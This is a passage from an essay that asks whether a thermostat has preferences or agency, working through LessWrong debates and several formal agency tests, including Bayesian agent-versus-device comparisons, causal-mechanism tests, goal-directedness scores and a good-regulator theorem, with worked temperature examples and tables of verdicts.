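The even-handed score ranks 18 °C above 23 °C, and the score that penalises cold more heavily ranks them the other way round, but both lead to the same switching. When it is 5 °C outside, an hour of heating brings a room at 18 °C close to 20 °C, while an hour without heating makes it colder, so heating scores better on both. From 23 °C, an hour of heating leads to 24.3 °C and an hour without it to 19.7 °C, so leaving the heater off scores better on both.

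If we judge each choice a minute ahead, the thermostat only ever compares temperatures less than a tenth of a degree apart. Below 20 °C, it goes for the warmer one, and above 20 °C, for the cooler one. Joining up these small comparisons gives

$$18 \prec 19 \prec 20 \succ 21 \succ 22 \succ 23$$

where $\prec$ means "ranks below" and $\succ$ means "ranks above". The ranking has two arms that meet at 20, and nothing connects a point on one arm with a point on the other. Mathematicians call such a ranking incomplete.

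The thermostat doesn't choose between 18 and 23 °C, even if we look far enough ahead for the room to reach either. When it is 5 °C outside and the room is at 21.25 °C, 67 minutes of heating would take the room to 23 °C, and 67 minutes without heating would take it to 18 °C. The thermostat leaves the heater off, which could suggest that it prefers 18 °C. But after about 34 minutes the room has cooled to 19.5 °C and the contact closes, so the room never reaches 18 °C. A device that had to commit to heating or not heating for the full 67 minutes would have to choose between the two outcomes, and the two scores would then favour different options.

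We also cannot find out which outcome a thermostat prefers by offering it a choice. We could connect its contact to a machine that moves it into a room at 18 °C when the contact closes and one at 23 °C when the contact stays open. In a cold place it would "choose" 18 °C, but if we swapped the wires it would "choose" 23 °C, so we would learn only how we had connected them.

People's rankings have gaps too. The LessWrong post *post your utility function* describes its author's attempt to list things he wanted and give them points. When he asked himself whether he would swap X for Y, and then Y for X, the answer to both was very often no. Two months later, he was sure only that his numbers had been completely wrong. A commenter pointed out that people tend to overvalue what they already have, so two refusals may not mean that X and Y are impossible to compare. Still, the author considered each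 swap before refusing it, which a thermostat has no way of doing.

An incomplete ranking matters if we want to help. Another commenter suggested that helping someone doesn't require a full utility function, only preferences that are consistent, and perhaps complete and transitive ("transitive" means that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C). If a thermostat has preferences at all, we would know that warming its room from 18 to 19 °C helped it, but we couldn't know whether warming the room from 18 to 23 °C did.

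An ordinary thermostat never has to give up one thing for another, but some thermostats do. McArdle and Julien's *BALANCE* describes a controller that balances a range of comfort levels against a monthly heating and cooling budget set by the user. It sometimes has to give up comfort to save money, so its behaviour gives some information about how it weighs the two.

### How much it would prefer 20

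Even a complete ranking wouldn't show how strongly the thermostat prefers 20 °C. The standard way to measure strength of preference is to offer gambles. Suppose someone can have a room at 19 °C for certain, or take a gamble that gives 20 °C with probability $p$ and 17 °C otherwise. If the penalty is 1 point for each degree below 20, the certain option has a penalty of 1 and the gamble has an average penalty of $3(1-p)$, so the gamble is better when $p$ is above 2/3. If the penalty is the square of the number of degrees, the gamble's average penalty is $9(1-p)$, and $p$ has to be above 8/9. Both penalties rank the temperatures in the same order, but when $p$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, the gamble is better under the first and worse under the second.

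The odds don't affect whether a thermostat switches on, though doing so is in a sense a bet, since the weather may change or the heater may fail. At 18 °C its contact closes whether the heater has a 1% or a 90% chance of overheating the room, so we can't infer from its switching whether it would accept the gamble at 2/3, at 8/9, or never.

We might try to measure the strength of the preference by how hard the heater works. A simple thermostat set to 20 °C runs the heater equally hard at 18 °C and at 8 °C, so we learn nothing from this. Some controllers supply more heat the further the room is from the set point, so we could use the heat supplied per degree as the measure. But an engineer can double that number to make the room warm up faster, and it would be odd to say that this makes the device want 20 °C twice as much.

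### An argument on LessWrong

The comments under *post your utility function* grew into a long argument in 2009 about what preferences are about. A sceptic about preferences applied a general form of the lamp argument to the thermostat. He argued that sabotaging its sensor shows that it "prefers" only that its reading match its setting. He thought people were no different, because we too evaluate only what is inside our own model of the world, and that it was a mistake to project anything more onto either. He therefore asked his main opponent to define "preference" in a way that alarm systems, thermostats and people could all satisfy.

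The opponent defined a preference as an ordering of lotteries over possible worlds. An agent looks for actions that make the actual world rank as high as possible, given what it knows. The sceptic accepted this as a useful technical meaning, different from the ordinary one. But he asked how an agent could get beyond its own model and determine the world itself, rather than only what it models as the world.

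The definition answers the question about the room and the sensor by stipulation. Possible worlds contain both, so an ordering of worlds can rank a warm room with a cold sensor above a cold room with a warm sensor. But the thermostat may not have such an ordering. It doesn't compare 18 with 23 °C or respond to probabilities, so an ordering of lotteries would be mostly our invention. The definition doesn't fit people perfectly either, if they often refuse to swap either of two options for the other.

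The sceptic was right that an agent can evaluate a distant outcome only by using something inside itself, but the agent's preference need not be about that inner thing. Newton's law of gravity is about planets even when it is written on a piece of paper. The opponent added that acting connects the model with the world, because the agent uses the model to choose an action and, by carrying it out, makes the world match the plan. The sceptic answered that a match is not enough, since a round rock matches the moon's shape but isn't about the moon.

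The best case against the sceptic was an imagined choice. Either your sister lives well on Mars but can never contact you, or she dies and a chatbot that feels nothing impersonates her in cheerful weekly chats. You will forget having chosen either way. The commenter who proposed the case would choose the sister's life without hesitation, even though the chatbot would give him happier years. The sceptic replied that the thought of killing her would hurt at the moment of choosing. It surely would, but because of what would happen to her, so the sceptic was relying on the preference he meant to explain away.

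A thermostat can't choose between a warm room and a warm sensor. To make that choice, a system needs to represent something distant, such as the room's temperature, separately from its own future evidence of it, so that it can give up one for the other. If we disconnect the heater and let the thermostat switch a powerful lamp beside its sensor instead, the sensor stays near 20 °C while the room cools to 5 °C. A person would object to the new wiring if they cared about the room, but might welcome the fuel savings if they cared only about the reading. The thermostat does neither, because it responds only to the temperature at its sensor and can't tell the two arrangements apart.

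### Which side does the regulating

The thermostat and the room affect each other, so although we have assumed that the thermostat regulates the room, we could instead treat the room as the system and the thermostat as its surroundings. The room's input is then heat, and its output is the temperature at the coil. Whenever the coil is cold, heat enters the room and the room warms the coil again. Described this way, the room seems to be keeping the thermostat at 20 °C, and we might ask whether the preference belongs to the room.

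The thermostat and the room affect each other, but in different ways. If we move the lever from 20 to 22, the room settles at 22 °C and the heater runs 68% of the time instead of 60%. Nothing in the room pushes the running time back to 60%. If we leave the lever at 20 and remove some of the room's insulation, the heater runs more, but the room still settles near 20 °C as long as the heater can keep up. So the lever sets a level that the loop maintains, and the room has no comparable part. By Powers's test, too, the thermostat is the controller. This is a reason to call the thermostat the regulator, but not to say that it prefers anything.

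Roles are harder to assign when there are two regulators. Suppose a heater set to 20 °C and a cooler set to 18 °C share a room, each with half a degree of slack and each able to shift the equilibrium by 25 °C. Between the two set points, both run and cancel out, so the room drifts towards the outside temperature. When it is 5 °C outside, the room cools until the cooler stops, then stays between 17.5 and 18.5 °C. When it is 33 °C outside, the room warms until the heater stops, then stays between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The room therefore stays near the cooler's set point in winter and the heater's in summer. Each machine acts as a disturbance to the other. If we treat the two as one system, it holds a different temperature in each season, and neither machine's setting shows which temperature the system "prefers".

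Finally, imagine a website with the same input-output mapping as the thermostat. A visitor types in the temperature and whether the heater is on, and the page displays "on" or "off". Hardly anyone would say that the website wants a warm room. A route planner does far more computing than a thermostat, but it doesn't strike us as wanting to get to the airport either.

The website's output isn't connected to its next input. If a visitor types 18, the page displays "on", and no room gets warmer. But if somebody sits by the heater, types in the room's temperature every minute and sets the switch to match the page, the room stays near 20 °C in any weather the ordinary thermostat could handle. The person doesn't need to know what the numbers mean or care about the temperature.

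The website's program is the same in both cases, so the program alone can't determine which outcome it would prefer. Like the control mechanism in Dennett's example, it could regulate the water in a tank instead. The definition of an agenda as the outcome that organises behaviour already relied on more than the program, because the score $V_G(x,y)$ can't be computed without knowing what each output leads to. A thermostat in its box has a mapping but no heater, so there is no more reason to say that it prefers a warm room than that it prefers a full tank.

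## What formal tests of agency say about a thermostat

Several researchers have put tests of agency into mathematical form. The tests give different results for a thermostat, even though nothing about the device is hidden. Each test requires more than the thermostat's input-output mapping, and people have to supply the rest, so what they supply may explain the different results.

### A goal against a rule

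*Agents and Devices* compares two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A device hypothesis states the input-output mapping directly. An agent hypothesis states a utility function and predicts that the system will usually choose the output that best serves that function. The test needs a record of what the system sensed and did, a list of hypotheses of each kind, and a prior probability for each hypothesis.

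Let $M_g$ be the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged by weight, give to the recorded outputs, and let $M_d$ be the same for the device hypotheses. If the two kinds start level, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

In the general version of the test, a hypothesis that takes $\ell$ bits to describe has a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its weight.

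Suppose "on when cold, off when warm" and "get the room near 20 °C" both predict the thermostat perfectly, and ignore all other hypotheses. Only the weights are then left to compare:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,\ell_g - \ell_d}}$$

| Length of the rule | Length of the goal | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 8 bits | 0.80 |
| 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.50 |
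| 10 bits | 12 bits | 0.20 |
| 10 bits | 20 bits | 0.001 |

I made up these lengths, but they show why Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge". Changing a length by a couple of bits can change the answer, and using a different programming language could easily change it by that much. Watching the thermostat for longer doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict every switch.

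One of their own suggestions could also produce the last row. They consider penalizing hypotheses for computing time, which would count against complicated devices. Since almost everything might then look like an agent, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. A thermostat's rule needs hardly any computing, so its penalty would still be about 10 bits, while a 10-bit goal would count as 20.

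The experiments used a triangle that an experimenter moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device hypothesis specified a move for each combination of the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which allows about $10^{14}$ fixed rules. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table scores each explanation by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the moves, so lower is better.

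| Path of the triangle | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

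The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if the agent hypotheses allow the goal to change. Otherwise, its loss as an agent is 92.1, and it counts as a device's.

The wall-follower is the case most like a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues admit that the triangle seems to want to avoid walls, but they think it no longer seems that way once we describe it by a simple rule. However, their list of goals didn't include avoiding walls, so the agent hypotheses could only explain the path as a bad way of reaching a balloon. The poor score of these hypotheses doesn't show that a goal about walls would have done worse than the rule.

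We can apply the formulas from these experiments to the thermostat with two readings. Give it ten cold readings and ten warm ones, and let the possible goals be near 20 °C, away from 20 °C, as hot as possible and as cold as possible. The device formula learns separately how the system behaves at each reading, while the agent formula learns a single error rate for all of them. This gives

$$M_d = \frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.008 \qquad M_g \approx \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{21} + \frac{1}{21}\right) \approx 0.024$$

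and a probability of 0.74 that the thermostat is an agent. After a hundred readings of each kind, it is 0.96. Two goals contribute to $M_g$ because the error rate can be anything up to 100%, so "away from 20 °C, but always wrong" predicts as well as "near 20 °C and never wrong". The other three wirings, including the heater that is always on, get the same probabilities as the normal one.

The probability is 0.96 only because the agent formula has less to estimate from the data than the device formula. If we replace the device formula with a list of the four wirings and a single error rate, the two formulas match exactly and the probability returns to one half.

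### Turning the heater into a cooler

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this kind of comparison. When a system makes only one binary choice, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it. The comparison also considers only what a system actually does, not what it would do if conditions changed. A rock may happen to be just the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

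They therefore define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice. It slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the ice makes it slip three quarters of the time. Setting off to the left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will do so.

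The test requires a causal model with two layers. One contains ordinary variables, such as the mouse's move and where the mouse ends up, and the other contains "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's rule for choosing. The experimenter changes one mechanism and checks whether the mouse's rule changes in response. A change to the ice has to last for many trials, because a mouse that meets the new ice only once has no chance to learn.

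Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. If the cooler is as strong as the heater and it is 5 °C outside, closing the contact leaves the room worse off an hour later than leaving it open would, whether the room starts cold or warm. The best of the four wirings is then "always off".

| | With the heater | With the cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Best wiring for a room near 20 °C | Normal | Always off |
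| Thermostat already on the wall | Normal | Normal |
| Thermostat whose designers know about the change | Normal | Always off |

The thermostat on the wall doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built something else, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that a trained machine learning system whose policy no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

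I think the negative verdict is more informative, although Charles Taylor's formula already gave it for a wrongly connected cooling unit. The positive verdict would apply just as well to a doorstop, since its makers would have made it thicker if doors had bigger gaps under them, so it shows only that somebody involved had a goal, which nobody doubted. But the negative verdict doesn't show that the thermostat has less of a goal than every animal, because an insect with fixed reflexes also fails the test unless we count its evolution as part of the insect.

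A slightly more complex thermostat could pass the test without its designers. It might close its contact, wait an hour, and reverse its rule if the room's temperature had moved the wrong way. But we could also describe this device as following one fixed rule that takes past readings into account, in which case its policy never changes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes the related criticism that we can draw the mouse's situation with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only if we include them.

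### A goal against a coin toss

That paper's own measure is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain utility than by tossing a coin. To calculate it, we need to know how often each reading occurs, what the system does at each one, what each output leads to, and which utility functions to consider.

For a system that makes one choice, the measure predicts output $d$ at reading $s$ with probability

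$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\,\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]$ is the utility to be expected from that output. The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At 0 the prediction is a coin toss, at large positive values the system nearly always picks the best output, and at large negative values it nearly always picks the worst. With $n$ outputs to choose from, the score is

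$$\max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s)\right] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69 ($\ln 2$), the maximum for a single choice between two options.

If we don't know the utility, we can name the variables it may depend on and take the highest score for any utility over those variables. I calculated this for the four wirings, with cold and warm readings equally common and 5 °C outside. In the first three columns, the utility may depend only on whether the room is near 20 °C an hour later, with a different definition of "near" in each column.

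| Wiring | Within 1 °C | Within 2 °C | Within 5 °C | Any utility over the later temperature | Any utility over the contact alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always on | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always off | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a margin of 2 °C, all the scores look sensible except the reversed thermostat's. The normal thermostat always succeeds and the reversed one always fails, so both are perfectly predictable. The always-on heater succeeds in the cold room and fails in the warm one, so assuming that it seeks or avoids 20 °C predicts its results no better than chance.

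This no longer works with a margin of 1 °C. In the warm room, the later temperature is 18.9 °C with the heater off and 23.5 °C with it on, so neither output brings the room within the margin. Only the cold room provides any evidence, and there every wiring scores as either a perfect seeker or a perfect avoider. A margin of half a degree, the thermostat's own slack, would give the same scores. With a margin of 5 °C, all four possible temperatures count as near, so the choice of output makes no difference and every score is 0.

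If we allow every utility over the later temperature, all four wirings get the top score. The four possible later temperatures are all different, so for each wiring, some utility favours exactly the two temperatures it produces. According to a footnote in the paper, leaving the system's own outputs out of the utility can avoid trivial results. That doesn't help here, because you can tell from the later temperature which output the thermostat gave. If we allow only utilities over the contact, ignoring the reading, the normal thermostat scores 0, since it closes the contact half the time. Allowing utilities that depend on both the reading and the contact would give all four wirings 0.69 again.

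The paper's experiments show how an easy goal affects the score in a more complicated setting. A simulated agent crosses a 4-by-10 grid to reach a goal square while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. Its score for pursuing the simulation's reward fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 18.9 with four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. But when a neural network searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the simulation's reward did.

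The measure improves on the best-output definition of an agenda in one way, which is that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. If we cut the wire to the heater, every score for the later temperature drops to 0, whereas under the best-output definition even an uninstalled thermostat has an agenda.

A score of 0.69 doesn't mean that the thermostat has a goal in any sense Bennett would accept. The measure compares the goal with a coin toss, never with the rule "on when cold, off when warm", which predicts the thermostat equally well. This is why the thermostat can get the highest possible score here and still be a borderline case in *Agents and Devices*. The paper that introduced the measure advises treating the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warns that scores can change when circumstances do. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the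 normal thermostat's score for staying within 2 °C drops from 0.69 to 0.35.

### Beliefs for every good regulator

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. Later researchers built many simple robots that do their jobs without any apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a version of the claim that uses a different definition of having a model. They prove that whenever a system regulates something successfully, an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as it senses more.

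The observer first chooses a "good set" of states. For a thermostat, this could be every state in which the temperature is between 19 and 25 °C. The system is a good regulator if the good set contains a "regulating set", which is one or more combined states of device and room that the two never leave once they are in it. The belief that goes with each state of the device is then the list of room states paired with it in the regulating set.

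We can work this out for the thermostat with thresholds at 19.5 and 20.5 °C, on a day when it is 5 °C outside, if it takes a reading every minute. These are two of the possible regulating sets:

| Regulating set | Belief when the contact is closed | Belief when the contact is open |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller one | The room is between 19 and 20.5 °C | The room is between 19.5 and 25 °C |
| The largest one | The room is between about 19 and 25 °C | The room is between about 19 and 25 °C |

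Suppose we use the smaller set, and the contact is open when a reading comes in below 19.5 °C. The room cools by less than 0.05 degrees a minute at this temperature, so a perfect reasoner could conclude that the room is now between 19.45 and 19.5 °C. The thermostat closes its contact, and the belief we ascribe to it becomes "between 19 and 20.5 °C". This is vaguer than it could be, but consistent with what the reasoner knows. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget information in this way, as long as it never rules out a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

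The largest set includes odd combinations, such as a closed contact in a room at 24 °C, which might occur for a minute after somebody fiddles with the wiring. This combination belongs in the set because the contact opens at the next reading and the room cools. But including all such combinations makes the two beliefs almost identical, so the thermostat hardly learns anything from its sensor. Both interpretations are valid, and nothing in the device favours one over the other.

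Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how trivial a model can be. It has a single state, so its belief never changes, and all we can say is that it believes things are fine and will stay fine. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs change with each clue. The thermostat's model is nearly as trivial as the doorstop's under the largest set and slightly less trivial under the smaller one.

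We can't use the theorem to determine whether the thermostat has an agenda, because the observer supplies the agenda at the start. An always-on heater in our room is also a good regulator if the observer sets the good set to 25 to 35 °C. When it is −10 °C outside, the normal thermostat has no regulating set between 19 and 25 °C, because the heater can't keep the room that warm. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the observer chooses where the system ends, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. They also point out that their definition treats the system and its surroundings almost symmetrically, so calling the thermostat the regulator, rather than the room, is part of the observer's stance.

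They still think that an interpretation depends on real patterns in how a system behaves. The calculation supports that view, since no interpretation with this good set exists for a reversed thermostat, which lets the room either cool to 5 °C or heat to 30 °C.

Their theorem builds on a research programme on "as-if" agency, which aims to make Dennett's intentional stance mathematically exact. Simon McGregor and Nathaniel Virgo co-wrote two papers in this programme. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) deals with attributing goals and beliefs to stochastic processes, systems whose behaviour is partly random. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes a coinductive approach. Coinduction defines something that never ends, such as a stream of outputs, by what it does now and what is left afterwards.

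### Whether the situation matters to the system

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a framework from September 2026, lists five things a system must have to be an agent: lasting intentions, perception, a way of appraising how much a situation matters, limits on what it may do, and the ability to revise its behaviour. A thermostat cannot appraise how much a situation matters, so it is not an agent under this framework.

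An evaluation counts as appraisal only if it combines the current input with something else the system keeps, such as a model of its task, and weighs how much the situation matters. Comparing a temperature with a stored threshold does neither. The framework is purely theoretical, so no experiment supports the choice of its five elements.

It is also unclear how much a thermostat would have to change for its response to count as appraisal. Some heating controllers keep a running total of past differences from the set point and supply more heat as the total grows. They combine the present reading with a record of the past, and they vary the strength of their response. If this is still not appraisal, the definition needs an account of what "matters" means that doesn't assume something matters to the controller.

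### Is agency relative?

The answers so far depend heavily on choices someone makes before calculating. Abel and colleagues think this is unavoidable, and that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame". Their frame is a set of four commitments, one for each property they think an agent needs. The properties come largely from Barandiaran and colleagues.

An agent must have a boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where we might count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. The example shows little more than that we have to choose which system we are asking about. A car and its engine have different weights, but that doesn't make weight relative to a frame. Similarly, the wall unit and the heated room are different systems, and one could be an agent while the other isn't. Abel and colleagues expect this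 reply, so they don't rest their case that agency is relative to a frame on boundaries alone.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings and a wall isn't when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues, who say that finding an agent in a causal model is "relative to a frame", which is the choice of variables. If our model of the heated room contains only the weather and the indoor temperature, it leaves out the contact, and we can't find anything acting in it. But this model is less complete than one that includes the contact, and the two don't contradict each other. The two drawings of the mouse's situation support Abel and colleagues better, because they describe the same facts but lead to different answers.

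Abel and colleagues say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can be understood as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C. To rule out trivial goals like this one, we need a principle that picks out the meaningful ones, and Abel and colleagues hold that the choice of principle is arbitrary.

Yet the sealed box from Powers's test would distinguish the broken thermostat from a working one. If the broken one sends the command "20 °C" to a separate heating system whatever its own sensor reads, the box won't change its output. Everyone who tries this will get the same result. It is still open whether we should call something a goal when the device would give the same output without sensing anything, and the answer depends on how we define "goal".

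Adaptivity is the clearest case of a missing definition. A thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes the rule that connects them. Abel and colleagues say that it is adaptive in one frame and not in another. We could equally say that "adaptive" has two meanings, only one of which fits the thermostat, and that using a separate word for each would remove the disagreement.

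Physics has a rule for converting speeds between reference frames. Someone standing on a platform and someone in a passing car can disagree about the speed of a train, but the rule converts one speed into the other, and both people will agree about whether the train hits the buffers. Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency. They say that their argument is purely philosophical so far, and that they have not defined reference frames precisely or proved their claim.

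The last step also has a gap. They argue that agency is relative because each of its four properties is. But all four could vary from frame to frame without ever being present together, and then the system would not be an agent in any frame. To show that the thermostat's agency is relative, we need one frame in which it has all four properties and one in which it doesn't. Such a pair isn't hard to find if we accept their very broad idea of a frame, so the gap matters more for stones than for thermostats.

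The table of scores for the four wirings is the better argument for relativity. Changing the meaning of "near" from 2 °C to 1 °C made an always-on heater look as goal-directed as a thermostat, and I can't find anything in the thermostat that makes 2 °C the right choice. Still, there can be good reasons for a choice that don't come from the device itself. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain. A margin that can't distinguish a thermostat from an always-on heater does badly by that standard, so choosing 2 °C over 1 °C would no longer be arbitrary.

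### The verdicts

| What the test asks | Verdict on the thermostat | Choice made before the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Does a goal or a mechanical rule explain its behaviour more simply? | Borderline when the goal and the rule are about equally long, but anywhere from 0.001 to 0.96 in the versions above | Which goals and rules to list, and how to weight them |
| Would it change its rule if its output had different effects? | No for the installed thermostat, yes for the thermostat with its designers | Whether the designers belong to the system |
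| How much better than a coin toss does a goal predict it? | From 0 to the maximum of 0.69, and always the same as for the reversed wiring | Which outcomes the goal may concern, and how finely to measure them |
| Can an observer interpret it as updating beliefs? | Yes, as long as it can keep the room in the good set, though the beliefs may hardly change | The system's boundary, the good set and the regulating set |
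| Does it appraise how much a situation matters? | No, so it is not an agent | That an agent must be able to do this |
| Does it have a boundary, actions of its own, a goal and adaptivity? | Yes in some frames and no in others | What counts as having each property |
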